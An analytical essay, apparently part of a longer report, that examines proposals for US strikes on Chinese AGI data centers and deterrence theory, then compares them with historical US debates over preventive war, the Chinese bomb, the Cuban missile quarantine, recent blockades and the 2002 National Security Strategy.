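Much of the CNAS report suggests that *h* is lower than a planner might assume. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would have to apply it to particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and this might sometimes fail. He is also unsure how hard China is trying to build AGI. He finds that it is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim of Chinese AI researchers, as it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be.

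The value of *s* is also doubtful. Destroying a data center leaves the researchers alive and their methods intact, and copies of the AI may exist elsewhere. A strike that only delays AGI removes much less of the risk than one that ends the program, unless the United States can use the delay to catch up or reach an agreement.

Timing is even harder. Stokes warns that AGI may emerge gradually or unobserved, in which case his four phases would blur together. If a breakthrough took Washington by surprise, its intelligence agencies would have failed to follow it, so they would probably know little about the event that would trigger a strike. To help with this, Stokes proposes tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, which would have to work before any of the more drastic plans could.

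The inequality also overstates the case for a strike, because it compares striking only with doing nothing. Washington could instead negotiate, steal the technology or speed up its own work, and a strike would have to be better than all of these.

### Why a plan is not a deterrent

MAIM has at least the outline of a deterrent threat, with an announced escalation ladder, a red line and some room for a rival that stays below it. Stokes's recommendations contain no public threat, no red line and no promise to spare China if it holds back. He could not yet draw a red line, because the exercise is meant to find out when the United States would want to intervene. China reaching AGI first, the event he worries about, would also make a poor red line, as even MAIM's defenders accept.

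A plan without these elements cannot deter, because deterrence works by changing what the adversary expects. A secret target list changes what the United States can do without changing what Chinese leaders expect. If a president used the list, the strike would disable the data centers regardless of what those leaders believed.

Planning may still be a first step toward a deterrent, because a government cannot credibly threaten an attack that it has no idea how to carry out. An exercise could show which signs of progress the agencies can detect, and a later administration could base a red line on them. Knowing that the United States had the means to strike might alone make Chinese leaders more cautious. But caution helps only if they can tell which activities to avoid. China could give up one very large training run if it knew that Washington feared that run, but it is unlikely to give up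 advanced AI altogether just because an American plan exists.

### What publication does

China learns from the published idea of a plan that some American strategists are considering an attack, but not how to avoid one. This matters because of the earlier condition for deterrence, (*p* − *q*)(*C* + *R*) > (1 − *p*)*B*, where *p* is the chance of being attacked after crossing the line and *q* is the chance of being attacked even after holding back. Suppose that China would lose nine times as much from an attack as it hopes to gain by crossing the line (*C* + *R* = 9 and *B* = 1), and that it puts *p* at 15 percent. If restraint would bring complete safety, *q* is zero, the left side is 1.35 and the right side is 0.85, so the threat deters. If China puts *q* at 10 percent, the left side falls to 0.45 and the same threat fails.

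Publishing the report without an assurance raises both probabilities. It also gives China reasons to disperse its data centers, strengthen their defenses and conceal its progress, which would make a later strike less effective. Because Stokes works for a think tank, he cannot commit the US government to attack or to refrain. A Chinese official who reads the report learns something about American thinking but receives no commitment that could make restraint look safe.

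The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026) covered the proposal at once, on September 4, under a headline that translates as *"The height of recklessness": US think tank actually proposes attacking Chinese data centers*. The quoted phrase apparently comes from Hartung, an American critic. According to the article's summary, the report uses a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure in China, which pushes technological competition directly toward a hot war. The military channel of China.com (中华网, 2026) carried a nearly identical headline and summary, so the two articles amount to a single reaction.

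These articles are media commentary and do not establish how the Chinese government views the proposal. According to the CNAS report, the US and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The Star reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI governance in Washington later in September. Stokes thought the best realistic outcome was that both sides would find those talks constructive. He favors combining diplomacy with contingency planning, as governments often do. But a published plan to attack makes it harder for the other side to believe that talks are meant to provide safety in return for restraint.

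### The same plan with the countries reversed

The "laggard state" in Stokes's discussion of sabotage could be either country. When his report appeared, the United States led in frontier AI by some months, according to an estimate from the research group Epoch AI cited by The Star. China was therefore the laggard, and every argument for an American contingency plan was also an argument for a Chinese one. Few people in Washington would call it deterrence if a Chinese institute published a proposal to rehearse strikes on data centers in Virginia. In the version of MAIM that Delaney examines, Chinese attacks might extend from American data centers to the energy infrastructure that supplies them.

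Each side's plan also gives the other a reason to act. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* first models the race as a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player in this game does better by turning on the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. In RAND's version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for both countries to sabotage each other. Neither country gains by holding back, because there is no later round in which the other could reward it.

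RAND's later models add repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might produce, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. A textbook example (the numbers are not RAND's) shows why the first two have opposite effects on the incentive to sabotage. Suppose each country gets 3 points a round if both hold back, 2 if both sabotage, and 4 if it alone sabotages, and that any sabotage leads to mutual sabotage in every later round. Let *d* be the chance, after each round, that the contest continues. Holding back is worth 3/(1 − *d*), and sabotaging first is worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is at least as good only if *d* is one half or more.

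A government that expects the first AGI to settle the rivalry permanently will set *d* close to zero as the breakthrough approaches and see little reason to hold back. If Stokes is right that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, the contest would continue after one side had it, and both countries would still have reason to fear retaliation and could still gain from cooperating.

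## Washington rejects preventive war on the Soviet Union, 1945 to 1955

For four years after 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build its own eventually. They had to either use their temporary lead to stop it or learn to live with a Soviet bomb. A small group of officers, politicians and intellectuals wanted to use the lead. Presidents Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower both refused, though Eisenhower returned to the idea several times before ruling it out.

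### The case for attacking while the lead lasted

Advocates of preventive war thought the Soviet Union was permanently hostile, was certain to get the bomb, and could decide an atomic war with its first blow. If so, waiting only meant a worse war later. Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, said in early 1946 that the one defense against an atomic bomb was to "hit it before it starts". In June 1948 faculty and students at the Air War College concluded that only military action, taken before the Soviets had atomic weapons, seemed able to make the country secure. RAND notes that the Air Force as an institution also stood to gain from the idea, because it would shift money from the other services to air power.

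In September 1945, Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, made the narrower suggestion that the United States consider attacking Soviet research facilities if Moscow refused international control of atomic weapons. This is the early proposal closest to MAIM, because the target was a weapons program and Moscow could in principle have saved it by accepting an agreement.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell has a reputation as an advocate of preventive war, though that label is disputed. RAND puts Winston Churchill and William Bullitt, a former ambassador to Moscow, among the most hawkish advocates. It lists Russell separately, with those who wanted to use the American atomic monopoly to compel Moscow to accept international control. The difference is real but small, because people who argued this way often added that if the pressure led to war, it was better to fight before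 the Soviets had the bomb. In a 1959 BBC interview, Russell said he had thought war might be necessary if Moscow kept refusing, and that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. He proposed compellence, with preventive war as the penalty for refusal, and the dispute is over which of those two terms should describe the proposal.

The Korean War made the argument over preventive war public. On August 25, 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews told a crowd at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should start an atomic war and become an "aggressor for peace". Soon afterward Major General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air Force's Air University, told an Alabama newspaper that he could break up Russia's "five A-bomb nests in a week". Truman reprimanded Matthews and had the Air Force remove Anderson from his post. In January 1951 Stuart Symington, a former Air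 Force secretary, wrote a memo proposing an air and naval war against China, and atomic bombing of the Soviet Union if it joined in. Truman called the memo "Top Secret malarky".

### Why NSC 68 rejected war

The government had already considered the question in private. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), a classified review of American strategy written by State and Defense officials, compared four courses: continuing current policy, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of the non-communist countries' strength. It recommended the build-up. RAND says Truman approved the paper in April 1950, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* says it still had no formal approval when the Korean War began that June.

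The National Security Council paper opposed war mainly because it would probably fail. An atomic attack would do great damage, but it probably would not make the Kremlin surrender, and Soviet troops could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. The long struggle that followed would wreck the Western European democracies that the United States was trying to protect. Many people, especially in those countries, would also doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to build a stable order afterward. The paper instead called for using military power to deter an attack while the United States worked to change the Soviet system "by means short of war".

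### Eisenhower reopens the question

By the summer of 1953, Eisenhower's first in office, the United States had about 1,000 atomic bombs. That spring the steering committee of Project Solarium, an exercise in which teams of experts developed competing strategies toward the Soviet Union, suggested adding an ultimatum to the options. Moscow would have two years to come to terms or face the prospect of general war. This was compellence in Schelling's sense, and Eisenhower's advisers rejected it. In August the Soviets tested a thermonuclear bomb.

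In a memorandum to John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, on September 8, Eisenhower reasoned that the Soviets must be considering using their atomic weapons for aggression, because they had blocked international control. The United States therefore had to be ready at every moment to inflict greater losses than it would suffer. That readiness would deter an attack, but if it had to continue indefinitely, the cost would drive the country either to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case the government would have to consider whether its duty to future generations was "to initiate war at the most propitious moment we could designate".

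Eisenhower argued that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union forever could create pressure to strike it, even without any sign that it was about to attack. He was not recommending a strike, but he saw preventive war as a possible result of deterrence as well as an alternative to it.

Eisenhower did not drop the idea. At a conference in Bermuda in December 1953, Churchill, again prime minister, suggested that the allies might act before Moscow had as many bombs as the United States. Eisenhower replied that perhaps, logically, they ought to consider it. In May 1954 a Joint Chiefs of Staff study group briefed him on a paper that proposed considering "deliberately precipitating war with the USSR in the near future", before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a serious threat to the American mainland. His response was noncommittal. On June 24 Dulles warned the National Security Council that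 the alliances might break up. Eisenhower asked whether the United States should now prepare to fight the Soviet Union, and added that he had never raised the question facetiously.

Eisenhower sounded much more certain in public. At a press conference on August 11, 1954, three months after sitting through a briefing that proposed preventive war, he called such a war an impossibility and said he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed it.

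### The policy papers of 1954 and 1955

Official papers moved steadily toward rejecting preventive war. In August 1954 Eisenhower approved the National Security Council's *Guidelines Under NSC 162/2 for FY 1956* (1954), which predicted that growing arsenals could produce "mutual deterrence". The guidelines also warned that the Soviets might attack if they thought a surprise strike could destroy the American ability to retaliate, so protecting that ability became a priority.

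A draft of the National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy*, prepared for a meeting on December 21, 1954, acknowledged that only an agreement or large-scale military action could stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. It ruled out starting such action as "not an acceptable course either to the U.S. or its major allies". A later paragraph rejected both preventive war and "acts intended to provoke war". Eisenhower approved the final policy, which included that rejection, on January 6, 1955.

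According to a bracketed passage that was also in the draft, Soviet leaders might feel they had no choice but to start a war if they decided that the United States was bent on one. The United States should therefore make clear, in what it said and did, that it did not mean to provoke a war. Renouncing preventive war thus gave the Soviets the assurance that American deterrence needed, and speeches like Matthews's undermined that assurance.

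### How much each reason mattered

The military case for preventive war was weak throughout the decade, though the reasons changed. Before the Soviets had atomic bombs, the United States had very few: two at the end of 1945, thirteen in July 1947 and fifty in July 1948. American bombers could have reached many Soviet targets only on one-way missions. In May 1949 a committee of senior officers estimated that the planned atomic offensive would cause six to eight million casualties and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect the offensive to bring surrender or keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe.

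By 1955 the American stockpile had grown to about 2,000 bombs, but the Soviets had an estimated 190 to 426. In February of that year, a Pentagon evaluation group reported that an American offensive would cause 77 million casualties, 60 million of them deaths, and still could not be relied on to neutralize Soviet atomic forces. Even if the offensive had destroyed 95 percent of the Soviet bombs, about 10 to 21 would have been left.

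Under the earlier inequality for a strike, *h* × *s* × *H* > *w* × *W*, advocates of preventive war had to assume a great deal. A preventive war makes war certain, so *w* is one. Suppose the chance of a later Soviet attack was 20 percent and fighting now would halve it. To justify a strike, the later attack would have to be more than ten times as bad as a war now. Some advocates did believe a later war could destroy the country. But the National Security Council's drafters thought a deliberate Soviet attack was unlikely over the next five years if the United States stayed strong, which implies a lower *h*.

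Victory would have left the United States with a defeated Soviet Union to deal with. In March 1954 Eisenhower said that occupying the defeated countries would be far beyond American resources. RAND found that none of the advocates of preventive war could say what to do with the Soviet Union afterward. This objection is weaker against a limited strike like the one Groves suggested, which would need no occupation, but the country could rebuild its program after such a strike.

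Allied opposition was also a military problem, because American bombers depended on overseas bases. In July 1950 American officials asked their British counterparts whether a Chinese intervention in Korea should lead to an attack on the Soviet Union, and dropped the idea when they found no support. The British were uneasy even about rapid atomic retaliation. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Dulles recorded that Churchill and his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, feared the United States would do something "morally repellant to most of the world". Their fear seems inconsistent with Churchill's other remark at Bermuda, but it suggests that a preventive war would have had little support in Europe.

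RAND considers the moral objection the most important reason Washington rejected preventive war. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said in 1950 that such a war would violate every moral principle of the American people. In a 1954 Gallup poll, 75 percent of Americans opposed going to war while the country still had the advantage in nuclear weapons. The weakness of American forces was probably not the main reason for the opposition, because it was secret and most opponents of preventive war did not know about it, while some of the generals who advocated such a war did.

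Truman and Eisenhower both accepted plans to destroy Soviet cities if war came, so their objection was to starting a war more than to the killing. RAND's ranking fits Truman, who rejected preventive war whenever it came up, but it fits Eisenhower less well. In his 1953 memorandum, Eisenhower suggested that duty to future generations might require starting a war, and practical questions about allies and occupation probably mattered more to him.

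### Preemption stays in the plans

Neither Truman nor Eisenhower gave up the option of striking first against an attack that was about to begin. NSC 68 observed that initiative and surprise would be great advantages early in an atomic war, and it called for American forces to be ready to strike, "if possible, before the Soviet blow is actually delivered". In January 1954 Eisenhower told members of Congress that they would impeach him if an attack threatened while they were away and he waited for them. In March 1956 he signed a policy that again rejected preventive war. Two weeks later he told the Joint Chiefs that he would launch the nuclear bombers as soon as he learned that Soviet troops were moving, since he could still recall the bombers.

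The distinction between preemption and prevention therefore affected what the armed forces had to prepare. Washington would have had to set a date for a preventive war, but to preempt a Soviet attack it needed early warning, bombers that could take off quickly and a way to recall them.

Some cases fell between preventive war and preemption. In January 1956 Eisenhower read a report concluding that even a month's warning would not save the country from catastrophic losses in a Soviet attack. He wrote in his diary that the only way to reduce those losses would be for the United States to launch a surprise attack during that month. He dismissed this as contrary to American traditions and politically impossible, since Congress would have to declare war in secret. An attack expected within a month is closer than the dangers that usually prompt preventive war, yet he objected to striking first in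 much the same terms as he had objected to preventive war.

### The Chinese bomb, 1963 and 1964

Washington later considered destroying the facilities where China was developing its first nuclear weapon, a much smaller operation that the MAIM paper cites as a precedent. At the end of the 1950s, the National Security Council had extended its rejection of preventive war to China. But President John Kennedy thought Mao Zedong would be harder to deter than the Soviet leaders and might sacrifice hundreds of millions of his own people.

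Kennedy hoped for Soviet help against China's nuclear program. In July 1963, while Averell Harriman was in Moscow negotiating a treaty to limit nuclear tests, Kennedy told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the program or accept American action. Khrushchev said that China was years away from being a nuclear power. There is no record that Harriman mentioned a strike. On July 31 a Pentagon official asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to attack the Chinese facilities with conventional weapons. They replied in December that such an attack was feasible, but recommended considering nuclear weapons.

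Under President Lyndon Johnson, officials argued over what a strike on China's nuclear facilities would achieve. Robert Johnson of the State Department's Policy Planning Council wrote in April 1964 that a Chinese bomb would not change enough to justify the political damage and military risks of a strike. The United States could not be sure it had found all the production sites, so China might have a bomb within a few years even after a strike. Henry Rowan of the Defense Department answered in September that the long-term danger was "horrendous". He thought bombing two key installations could set China back two to five years and might discourage it from rebuilding. Other officials worried about the precedent and asked whether an American strike would encourage Egypt to attack Israel's nuclear facilities.

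On September 15 the president accepted his advisers' recommendation against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. They still wanted to ask Moscow about a joint warning to China or even joint military action. Ten days later McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, raised the subject over lunch with the Soviet ambassador, who seemed to take the Chinese bomb for granted. China tested its first bomb on October 16.

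RAND concludes that the lack of Soviet cooperation was the greatest obstacle, because key officials thought a strike might be politically acceptable if Moscow took part or at least did not object. The limited benefit also mattered, since even a successful strike would only have delayed the program. China later built a fairly small nuclear force and did not use it to coerce its neighbors, though it reportedly helped Pakistan's nuclear program. The episode supports the MAIM paper's claim that a powerful state will consider disabling a rival's program, but it counts against the prediction that the state will do so, because the United States did not strike a far weaker rival.

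Officials on both sides of the argument called the strike "preemptive", although no Chinese attack was near and the strike was meant to disable a future capability. They were not practicing deterrence either, because the joint warning never went out. China therefore had no American demand to comply with and no promise of safety if it stopped.

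## The Cuban missile crisis and the choice of the word quarantine

In October 1962, the United States came much closer to bombing Soviet missile sites in Cuba than it did to striking China's nuclear facilities, an option it rejected two years later. President Kennedy instead ordered the navy to intercept weapons bound for the island, and called the operation a "quarantine" because "blockade" implied war. On television he demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles already there, and he left it a way to comply.

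### An air strike, a blockade or diplomacy

An American U-2 spy plane photographed the sites on October 14, and Kennedy learned of them two days later. He gathered a group of advisers that became known as the ExComm (Executive Committee). RAND lists five options that the group debated: doing nothing, diplomacy, a naval blockade, air strikes and an invasion. The advisers quickly ruled out doing nothing and thought diplomacy would fail without a threat behind it.

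RAND classes the air strikes and the invasion as preventive attacks because an unprovoked Soviet launch from Cuba seemed unlikely. Colman (2019), in *Towards ‘world support’ and ‘the ultimate judgment of history’*, cites an American estimate that the missiles would enlarge a Soviet first salvo against the continental United States by over 40 percent. RAND judges that they still could not have disarmed American nuclear forces. But analysts expected the medium-range missiles to be ready within a week and the longer-range ones in December. As with Osirak, the danger was distant, but the chance to remove it easily would soon be gone.

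Leonard Meeker, the State Department's deputy legal adviser, took notes at a meeting on October 19, which Teaching American History published as *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said it was "now or never" for an air strike. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, favored a strike because a blockade would leave the missiles in place. Dean Acheson also favored a strike, though as secretary of state in 1950 he had called preventive war a violation of every American moral principle.

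Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, objected that a strike would recall Pearl Harbor. He said it would kill thousands of Cubans and many Russians without warning, and that a sneak attack was not in American traditions. According to RAND, he also wrote during the crisis that he now understood "how Tojo felt when he was planning Pearl Harbor", referring to Japan's prime minister in 1941.

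Robert Kennedy objected to the surprise of an air strike more than to its aim. That same afternoon he said it would be better for "our children and grandchildren" to eliminate the Soviet threat now, since the odds would only get worse. This is the usual argument for a preventive attack. A blockade met his objection because it gave warning, and when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that an air strike could still follow, Kennedy firmly supported a blockade as the first step.

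A strike also raised practical doubts. The military could not promise to destroy every missile, and a Soviet commander might fire any that were left. Meeker asked who would govern Cuba afterward, and some others thought an invasion might have to follow. On October 20 the ExComm narrowly chose the blockade, though many members expected it to fail.

### Why the lawyers avoided "blockade" and "self-defense"

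In a blockade, a state uses warships to keep the vessels of all nations from entering or leaving an enemy's ports. It must enforce the blockade effectively and impartially, and it may seize ships that try to get through. Traditionally, only a state at war had these rights. In the nineteenth century some powers also used "pacific" blockades to collect debts or settle similar disputes, but these applied only to the ships of the blockaded country. Neither kind suited Kennedy, who wanted to search Soviet and other foreign ships without going to war.

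The Justice Department (1961) had already advised that a blockade was a belligerent act, ordinarily justified only by a state of war. In September 1962, before anyone had found the missiles, the State Department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, doubted that either kind of blockade would be lawful against Cuba.

The United States could have given a blockade a legal basis by declaring war. In *Gilpatric's handwritten notes of meeting, October 17*, the deputy defense secretary recorded a proposal to declare war on Cuba, blockade all its shipping and tell the United Nations that this was self-defense. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, thought the Soviets would be more likely to respect a blockade with a firm legal basis. President Kennedy opposed declaring war because he expected it to create pressure to attack the missile sites.

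The Office of Legal Counsel's *Legal and Practical Consequences of a Blockade of Cuba* (1962) is an unsigned memorandum of October 19 that Meeker may have written. It says a declaration of war would add nothing, and calls the doctrine that a blockade requires a state of war "utterly tautological", since other states would infer the war from the blockade. The UN Charter was the harder obstacle. Self-defense was "a difficult argument" because there had been no armed attack. The memorandum says it would be easier to act in an emergency on behalf of a regional organization and ask it to ratify the action afterward. This would hardly justify an assault on Cuba, it concedes, but could justify a blockade, which the United States could lift if the organization refused to ratify it.

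At the meeting that day, Meeker proposed a "defensive quarantine" based on a vote by the Organization of American States (OAS). Under the Rio Treaty of 1947, two-thirds of the members could recommend using armed force against a danger to the peace of the hemisphere. Acheson thought self-defense was enough justification and would not accept OAS approval as a condition. Robert Kennedy also thought there was ample legal basis for a blockade. When Meeker replied that this depended on the OAS, Kennedy answered, "That's all political; it's not legal."

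Meeker's approach prevailed. President Kennedy announced the quarantine on October 22, and the OAS endorsed it the next day. His proclamation of October 23, "Interdiction of the Delivery of Offensive Weapons to Cuba", prohibited missiles, bombers, bombs, warheads and the equipment to support them. It also let the secretary of defense add to the list.

According to Colman, Meeker explained that the word "quarantine" was meant to avoid implying a state of war. It also echoed a 1937 speech in which Franklin Roosevelt urged peace-loving nations to "quarantine" aggressors, and it avoided comparison with the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and 1949. The State Department defined a quarantine as a selective effort to keep offensive weapons out of Cuba, whereas a blockade was part of a war and forced a state to comply by crushing its economy.

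Chayes later wrote that the government had not claimed self-defense under Article 51 because doing so would have implied that "national discretion not international law" governed the situation. Any government could then have decided for itself when a neighbor's weapons justified force. The United States had particular reason to worry about that precedent, because it had nuclear missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet border. A State Department planner admitted privately that calling those missiles defensive and the Cuban ones offensive was a "plain, subjective rationalisation".

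Relying on the OAS set a different precedent. The Charter requires the Security Council to authorize enforcement action by regional bodies, and in September Chayes had considered the Soviet veto an insurmountable obstacle. Harlan Cleveland, who handled international organizations at the State Department, warned after the crisis that the Soviet Union could use the same argument to justify turning its own alliance, the Warsaw Pact, against an Eastern European country seeking freedom.

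### Which ships the navy stopped

Thompson insisted on 24 hours between announcing the quarantine and enforcing it, so that Moscow could send its captains new orders. On October 24, 16 of 19 Soviet ships turned back before the US Navy had to stop them, including those that American officials thought were carrying missiles.

According to an intelligence note in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, the tanker *Bucharest* reported that it was carrying petroleum, and the Americans let it pass. If the quarantine had covered fuel, Moscow would have had to turn the tanker back or defend it. In four weeks the navy detained and inspected only one ship, the *Marucla*, which was Panamanian-owned, registered in Lebanon and under Soviet charter.

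The quarantine's narrow scope did more to keep the peace than its name, which did not stop Khrushchev from complaining that the operation violated freedom of navigation and that the OAS had no authority to approve it. But the name and the scope were connected, because officials who had defended the operation as selective would have found it harder to justify stopping food or fuel.

### How allies and lawyers judged it

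The OAS vote mattered more for the blockade's legitimacy than for the decision to impose it. On October 22 the president told congressional leaders that he would go ahead with an illegal blockade if the OAS refused. Robert Kennedy had worried that a failed or delayed vote would put the president in an impossible position, but Edwin Martin, the State Department's Latin America chief, had reassured him by forecasting 14 votes at once and perhaps 17 to 19 within a day. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Colman cites, attributes the favorable result partly to "deft coercion" involving American economic aid.

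Other allies supported Washington without being convinced by its legal arguments. British government lawyers agreed that the quarantine could not count as a pacific blockade, because it applied to other countries' ships. They considered the argument that the missiles were an imminent threat, but noted that the American action seemed designed "to prevent the threat becoming imminent". By the standard distinction, that purpose is preventive. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan nevertheless called legal criticism "sterile and irrelevant". Australian officials saw that the Soviet Union might one day "quarantine" American weapons based in Australia, but their government gave more weight to the alliance.

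Some of the sharpest criticism came from Richard Gardner of the US mission to the UN, who wrote privately that a blockade could not be justified "by its selectivity or by using some other name". The Office of Legal Counsel memorandum supports him on selectivity, since it notes that a state could blockade all cargo or only certain kinds. According to Opinio Juris' *Remembering Abe Chayes on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), the international lawyer Quincy Wright thought the quarantine clearly illegal. The French sociologist Raymond Aron, in *International Law*, compared Kennedy's lawyers to the jurists whom Frederick the Great left to justify his conquest of Silesia, though he conceded that precedent gave them a case. Most American jurists who published an opinion in the next year or two found the quarantine lawful.

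The critics had the better legal argument. Stopping foreign ships on the high seas was a use of force whatever it was called, as Meeker himself told the ExComm. But the quarantine was a different policy from a full blockade, because Cuba could still import food and fuel.

### Deterrence at sea, compellence on land

For weapons still at sea, the quarantine worked much like deterrence, because the navy drew a line and left Moscow to decide whether to cross it. Kennedy also demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles already in Cuba. This was compellence, a demand that they undo something they had done, and the quarantine could not enforce it. On October 25 the ExComm heard that Soviet crews seemed to be working faster to finish the medium-range sites.

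Kennedy needed a further threat and concessions to get the missiles removed. On October 27 he threatened to attack Cuba unless the Soviets dismantled them. He also publicly offered a pledge not to invade the island and privately agreed to remove the American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal the next day. The quarantine continued until November 20 because the two governments were still arguing over Soviet bombers in Cuba.

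Moscow could therefore comply in stages, first by turning its ships around, then by removing the missiles and finally the bombers. This made giving in less humiliating than it usually is under compellence. The pledge not to invade also let Soviet representatives say that the missiles were no longer needed because Cuba was now safe. The pledge provided the assurance that deterrence and compellence both need. The United States had organized an invasion by Cuban exiles in 1961, so Moscow had reason to fear that Cuba would be attacked whether or not it had missiles. In the earlier formula, the pledge lowered *q*, the chance of being attacked despite complying.

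RAND treats the quarantine as a coercive alternative to preventive attack. That is true of the quarantine alone, but the attack Kennedy threatened on October 27 would still have been preventive. If Khrushchev had refused to withdraw the missiles, the quarantine might have become the first stage of the attack it was meant to avoid.

### "Quarantine" and "blockade" in 2025 and 2026

American officials returned to the distinction in December 2025, when President Donald Trump announced a "blockade" of US-sanctioned oil tankers off Venezuela. Pentagon officials preferred "quarantine", according to *Trump's blockade of sanctioned Venezuelan oil raises new questions about legality* (Finley, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). A defense official said that a blockade is an act of war requiring a formal declaration and enforcement against all traffic, whereas a quarantine is a selective, preventive measure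 against specific illegal activity. Mark Nevitt, a law professor and former navy lawyer, called the operation "almost like a junior varsity blockade" because it used a wartime tool selectively.

By December 24 the White House had ordered US forces to concentrate on enforcing a "quarantine" of Venezuelan oil, an official told Reuters (*White House orders military to focus on 'quarantine' of Venezuela oil*, 2025). The purpose was economic pressure. In January, after US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the quarantine was a way to press Maduro's successors. The American demands included cutting ties with Iran and Cuba and stopping drug trafficking (Judson, *Rubio Says Oil 'Quarantine' Gives US Leverage Over Venezuela*, 2026).

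The Venezuelan operation was compellence, and it had little in common with the quarantine of 1962 except the name. Kennedy's navy kept weapons out of Cuba but let oil through, while the Venezuelan operation targeted the oil exports that the country's economy depended on. By the State Department's 1962 definitions, the operation was closer to a blockade.

The United States was already at war with Iran, so officials had no such reason to avoid the word there. In April 2026 US Central Command (CENTCOM) announced a "blockade" of Iranian ports and said it would apply impartially to ships of all nations, as the traditional law requires. According to CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces to Resume Naval Blockade Against Iran* (2026), its forces redirected more than 140 vessels between April 13 and June 18, and the blockade was to resume on July 14.

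In 2026, Cuba was again the subject of a dispute over the word "blockade". In January, Trump threatened tariffs on countries that supplied Cuba with oil. Rubio told a Senate committee in June that the United States was not blocking oil shipments. Xinhua's *Cuba rejects Rubio's claim that U.S. does not block oil shipments* (2026) quotes the Cuban foreign minister asking what else the tariff threat amounted to. Just Security's *The United States-Cuba Oil Embargo and International Law* agrees with Rubio on the term, because the United States had apparently not seized any ships under its Cuban oil measures. It nevertheless concludes that the campaign unlawfully coerced Cuba.

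## The 2002 National Security Strategy calls prevention preemption

Kennedy's lawyers avoided claiming self-defense over Cuba because they feared setting a precedent. Forty years later, President George W. Bush made such a claim in the National Security Strategy of September 2002, a report that presidents must by law send to Congress. He announced that the United States would "act preemptively" against terrorists and against "rogue states" seeking nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

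Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser who oversaw the drafting, presented the strategy as an answer to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Keller and Mitchell show that its central idea, striking first, was older. Several people who later joined the Bush administration had recommended it in policy papers from 1992 to 2000, with Iraq as the main target.

### How the wording moves from preemption to prevention

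The White House's *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, the strategy's fifth chapter, argues for striking first. Its argument begins with the legal tradition that a nation need not suffer an attack before defending itself against forces that pose an imminent danger, which is preemption in the standard sense. The next sentence says that scholars "often conditioned the legitimacy of preemption" on an imminent threat, usually a visible mobilization of armies, navies and air forces. This wording treats imminence as a condition that lawyers attached to preemption, although it is part of the standard definition.

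The strategy's next sentence calls on the United States to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to the capabilities and objectives of its present enemies. A state can have a dangerous capability and a hostile objective for decades without being about to attack anyone, so a test based on them is a test for preventive attack. From this point on, the strategy uses "preemption" to cover prevention too.

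The White House justified the change by pointing to weapons that an enemy can conceal easily, deliver covertly and use without warning. Such weapons are a good reason not to insist on seeing an army at the border, because an attack may be imminent without visible signs. But the policy depends on the claim that a threat is imminent whenever visible signs are missing, which does not follow.

The chapter goes on to state that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of the attack. That wording could cover not knowing which day an attack will come or not knowing whether it will come at all. A clearer passage calls for stopping rogue states "before they are able to threaten or use" these weapons, which means acting before an attack with them could be imminent.

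The 2004 edition of the Pentagon's dictionary, as quoted by RAND, kept the older definition of preemption, which required "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent." By contrast, *U.S. National Security Strategy Based on American Values* (Garamone, 2002), an article for a military audience, used the new definition, attacking a threat before it materializes. But the article's classic case, Israel's 1967 strike, was an example of preemption in the older sense.

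Richard Haass, the State Department official who wrote the strategy's first draft, was more open about the change. In a January 2003 speech that RAND quotes, he said the conventional distinction between preemption and "preventive action" had begun to break down. He argued that rogue regimes hid their capabilities and that underestimating catastrophic weapons could be too dangerous.

### Concealed weapons and enemies who may not be deterrable

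The White House argued that traditional deterrence would not work against terrorists who sought martyrdom and had no state to lose. The Heritage Foundation's *The New National Security Strategy* supported this argument by observing that Osama bin Laden and the Taliban could have expected an American response to their attacks but acted anyway. The Taliban example is harder for critics to dismiss because the Taliban governed a country and lost it.

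The White House said only that threats of retaliation were "less likely to work" against rogue-state leaders who gambled with their people's lives. It also warned that these states sponsored terrorists and might arm them. A government that fears such a transfer could still try to deter it, because the supplying state has territory and leaders to lose.

The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" made the danger harder to assess. Keller and Mitchell point out that it let officials support warnings of a mushroom cloud with evidence of possible chemical weapons, which are far less destructive than nuclear ones. Greg Thielmann, who wrote about intelligence for *Hitting First*, the book by Keller, Mitchell and colleagues, had told State Department analysts to avoid the acronym WMD and name the type of weapon instead.

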